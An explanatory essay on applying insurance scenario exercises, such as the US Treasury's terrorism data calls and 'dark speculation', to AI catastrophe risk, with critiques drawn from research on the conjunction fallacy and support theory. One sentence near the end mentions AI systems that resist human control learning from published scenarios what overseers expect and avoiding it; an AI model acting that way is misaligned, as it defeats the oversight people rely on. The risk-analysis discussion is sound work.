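Every year, US insurers have to estimate the losses from an imaginary terrorist attack. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains how this works and proposes a similar exercise for AI. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Under it, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism coverage, and in an extreme case the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

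To find out how large those losses could be, the Treasury Department publishes a "data call" that describes a hypothetical attack and specifies its location, the immediate damage and the assumptions all insurers must use. Each insurer then calculates what it would owe its customers and how much of that the government would pay. Suppose an insurer would owe $1 billion, must bear the first $200 million itself, and pays 20% of the rest. It would pay $360 million and the government $640 million. A contractor combines the insurers' answers, so the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. In one very severe scenario, losses exceeded $240 billion.

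The Treasury has run 11 data calls. Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers have had to take part, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 companies seem to have responded in 2017. By comparison, 57 firms took part in the 2023 exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which has studied disaster scenarios for decades. The whole Treasury program costs the government $4–7 million a year.

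Insurers know their own policies, so adding up hundreds of their answers probably gives a decent estimate of insured losses. The total leaves out uninsured losses and counts deaths and injuries only through the resulting claims. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2019 that the program had strengthened the private market for terrorism insurance. This is good evidence that the program works as insurance. It is not evidence that the loss estimates are accurate, because the hypothetical attacks have not happened.

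The Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack takes place, so they estimate its damage and not its probability. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit argue that such estimates would carry over to AI, because an AI-assisted attack would cause much the same kinds of damage as any other. This is a good argument, but the exercise would measure uplift only where AI makes an attack more destructive. If AI made an attack ten times as likely and changed nothing else, the insurers would give the same estimate as before.

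They accept that each scenario is narrow, while an AI catastrophe might be global and trigger other catastrophes. But they argue that nobody can know whether the method will work for AI without trying it, and that trying it would require few resources.

### How "dark speculation" works

In an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) proposed asking underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, for the probability as well. They divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Each round of the process moves one catastrophe from unimagined to imagined:

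1. A scenario team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The organizers combine these figures with estimates based on real events, publish the result, and start again.

The underlying model comes from insurance. Total losses up to time *t* are

X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, for i = 1, 2, …, N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and Zᵢ is the cost of the *i*th. If catastrophes happen *λ* times a year on average and cost *ξ* each on average, the expected loss is *λ* × *ξ* per year. The full model also includes small, gradual losses, which the scenario process ignores.

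In an invented example, two incidents in ten years cost $3 billion and $5 billion. Then *λ* is 0.2, *ξ* is $4 billion, and the expected loss is $0.8 billion a year. The scenario team describes a catastrophe that has never happened, and the underwriters give it a 1% chance per year and a cost of $100 billion. This adds $1 billion a year, for a total of $1.8 billion. Carpenter and colleagues call this total the "process-knowable risk estimate".

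They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who uses only history but has some chance *π* of noticing an imagined risk anyway. On average, her estimate is lower by

(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*

for each imagined risk. If *π* is 20% in the example, she is $0.8 billion below the total and expects losses of $1 billion a year. She also underestimates how much losses could vary. The benefit of writing scenarios is greatest in the early rounds, and it shrinks if ordinary analysts get better at noticing new risks by themselves.

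### What the result depends on

The formula measures how far the historical analyst falls short of the new estimate, not of the true risk. It can therefore show she is wrong only if the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assume that these errors average zero.

Without that assumption, writing scenarios can make the estimate worse. Suppose the imagined catastrophe adds $0.1 billion a year. An analyst who ignores it underestimates the total by $0.1 billion, while underwriters who put it at $1 billion overestimate the total by $0.9 billion. Ignoring a risk gives a more accurate total than including an estimate more than twice its true size. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none for evaluating risk if it produces new scenarios. That is reasonable for finding risks,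 but it may well fail for estimating them, because expert panels on catastrophic misuse have differed by a factor of ten or more. A government that fears missing a catastrophe much more than overpreparing for one might still prefer the high estimate.

The model also requires a finite average loss, which is a strong assumption when losses have a heavy tail. It assumes that catastrophes occur independently and at a steady rate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and that damage to a power grid may spread to transport and finance. Scenarios also must not overlap, or the total will count the same danger twice.

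Deciding how much detail to include is perhaps the hardest practical problem. Carpenter and colleagues want rich, specific stories, and underwriters need details to estimate a loss. But each added detail makes the scenario less likely, and an attack at an exact address on an exact date has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters must therefore estimate the frequency of all attacks of roughly that kind, and somebody has to decide which attacks are similar enough to count.

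### Why the writers should not set the price

The scenario writers and the underwriters must be independent so that how frightening a story is doesn't affect the probability assigned to it. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a "red line event", one with an expected loss so high that a regulator would ban or delay AI. If anxious writers describe an enormous catastrophe and the underwriters are equally anxious, the estimate may cross the red line by mistake. This is most likely in the early rounds, when a single story has the most influence on the total. An analyst who had never considered the story would not make this error.

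Skeptical underwriters can prevent this by giving implausible stories a probability close to zero, and that probability has to fall as the imagined disaster grows. If they gave every story the same 1% chance, a writer could push a scenario past any red line by adding deaths to it.

Carpenter and colleagues assume this independence without testing it. Insurers have long practice estimating damage, but much less judging how often an unprecedented attack will occur. They would also be reading the same story as everyone else. The two teams are supposed to learn from each other over repeated rounds, so they may come to share assumptions. The organizers could check for this by giving some underwriters the full story and others a one-line summary. If those with the full story gave a much higher probability, its vividness would be a likely cause.

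Another difficulty is that malicious people might learn from published scenarios, as Carpenter and colleagues concede. They also suggest keeping some scenarios private, in case AI systems that resist human control learn what behavior their overseers are ready for and avoid it.

### How stories change probability judgments

Adding a detail to an event can never make it more likely, because P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). People often judge the more detailed event to be more likely, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known problem described a woman called Linda who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

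Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two together. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, so they rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though it cannot be more likely.

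The wording of the question affects how often people make the error. In a problem about a health survey, about two-thirds of participants made it when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, but only a quarter did when they asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. Organizers could similarly ask underwriters how many of 10,000 comparable years they would expect to include an attack.

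Dividing an event into parts has a related effect. According to Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "a catastrophe" has support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has support of 9, so the judged probability of a catastrophe is 10%. An analyst then replaces "a catastrophe" with three specific routes to catastrophe, each with support of 0.6. Their total support is 1.8, which raises the judged probability to about 17% without any new evidence.

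In one experiment, Stanford students judged that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. But the same procedure raised the estimate for unnatural deaths from about a third to about a half, when the true figure was below 10%. Splitting an event into specific causes therefore improves estimates if people had underestimated its probability and worsens them if they had overestimated it. Nobody knows whether people underestimate or overestimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

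Unpacking an event into examples can lower estimates of its likelihood as well as raise them. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people sometimes judge an event less likely when the examples are unusual. A team that writes only exotic scenarios could therefore make the whole category seem implausible.

Vivid causes can also affect what people will pay for insurance. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for life insurance on a flight. Participants offered an average of $14.12 for cover against terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

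Studies of scenario exercises have mixed results. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with contrasting scenarios, which is useful because most people's ranges are too narrow. The benefit disappeared when the scenarios were too extreme to be believable, as scenarios of catastrophe may be. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described asking experts to work through possible futures for Canada and Japan. After they did so, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who were usually better forecasters.

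One remedy is to describe the opposite outcome in equal detail. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem in which AI forecasting models are prompted to explain why the consensus forecast might have turned out much too high, then much too low. For misuse, analysts could explain both how an attack succeeded and how ten years passed without one. In the example above, doubling the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 18 would lower the judged probability of catastrophe from 17% to about 9%.

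### Inflated risks and missing ones

Critics of AI scenarios say that vivid stories have already distorted priorities. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that fears often rest more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology. Scenario writers can therefore test a scenario by asking whether the attacker had an easier way to do the same harm. But AI systems are becoming cheap and easy to use, so the same preference could lead terrorists to use them.

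Lawson's *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026) argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamic extremism in the late 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. Others draw the opposite lesson from September 11. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) recalls that the official commission on the attacks blamed a "failure of imagination". Both views could be right, since officials can worry about elaborate attacks with new technology and still fail to imagine a simpler one.

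The best reply to the critics is that leaving a scenario out of a risk model has the same effect on the total as giving it zero probability, even if the analyst thinks it is possible. Writing down a scenario, even an exaggerated one, lets critics challenge its probability.

This is a strong argument for writing scenarios, but it doesn't justify believing the probabilities that come to mind while reading them. A story can be useful without a probability if it includes a point where somebody could have prevented the loss, and Carpenter and colleagues make this a condition for planning countermeasures. If the same measure would stop the attack in five very different stories, a government has good reason to consider paying for it before anyone agrees which story is most likely.
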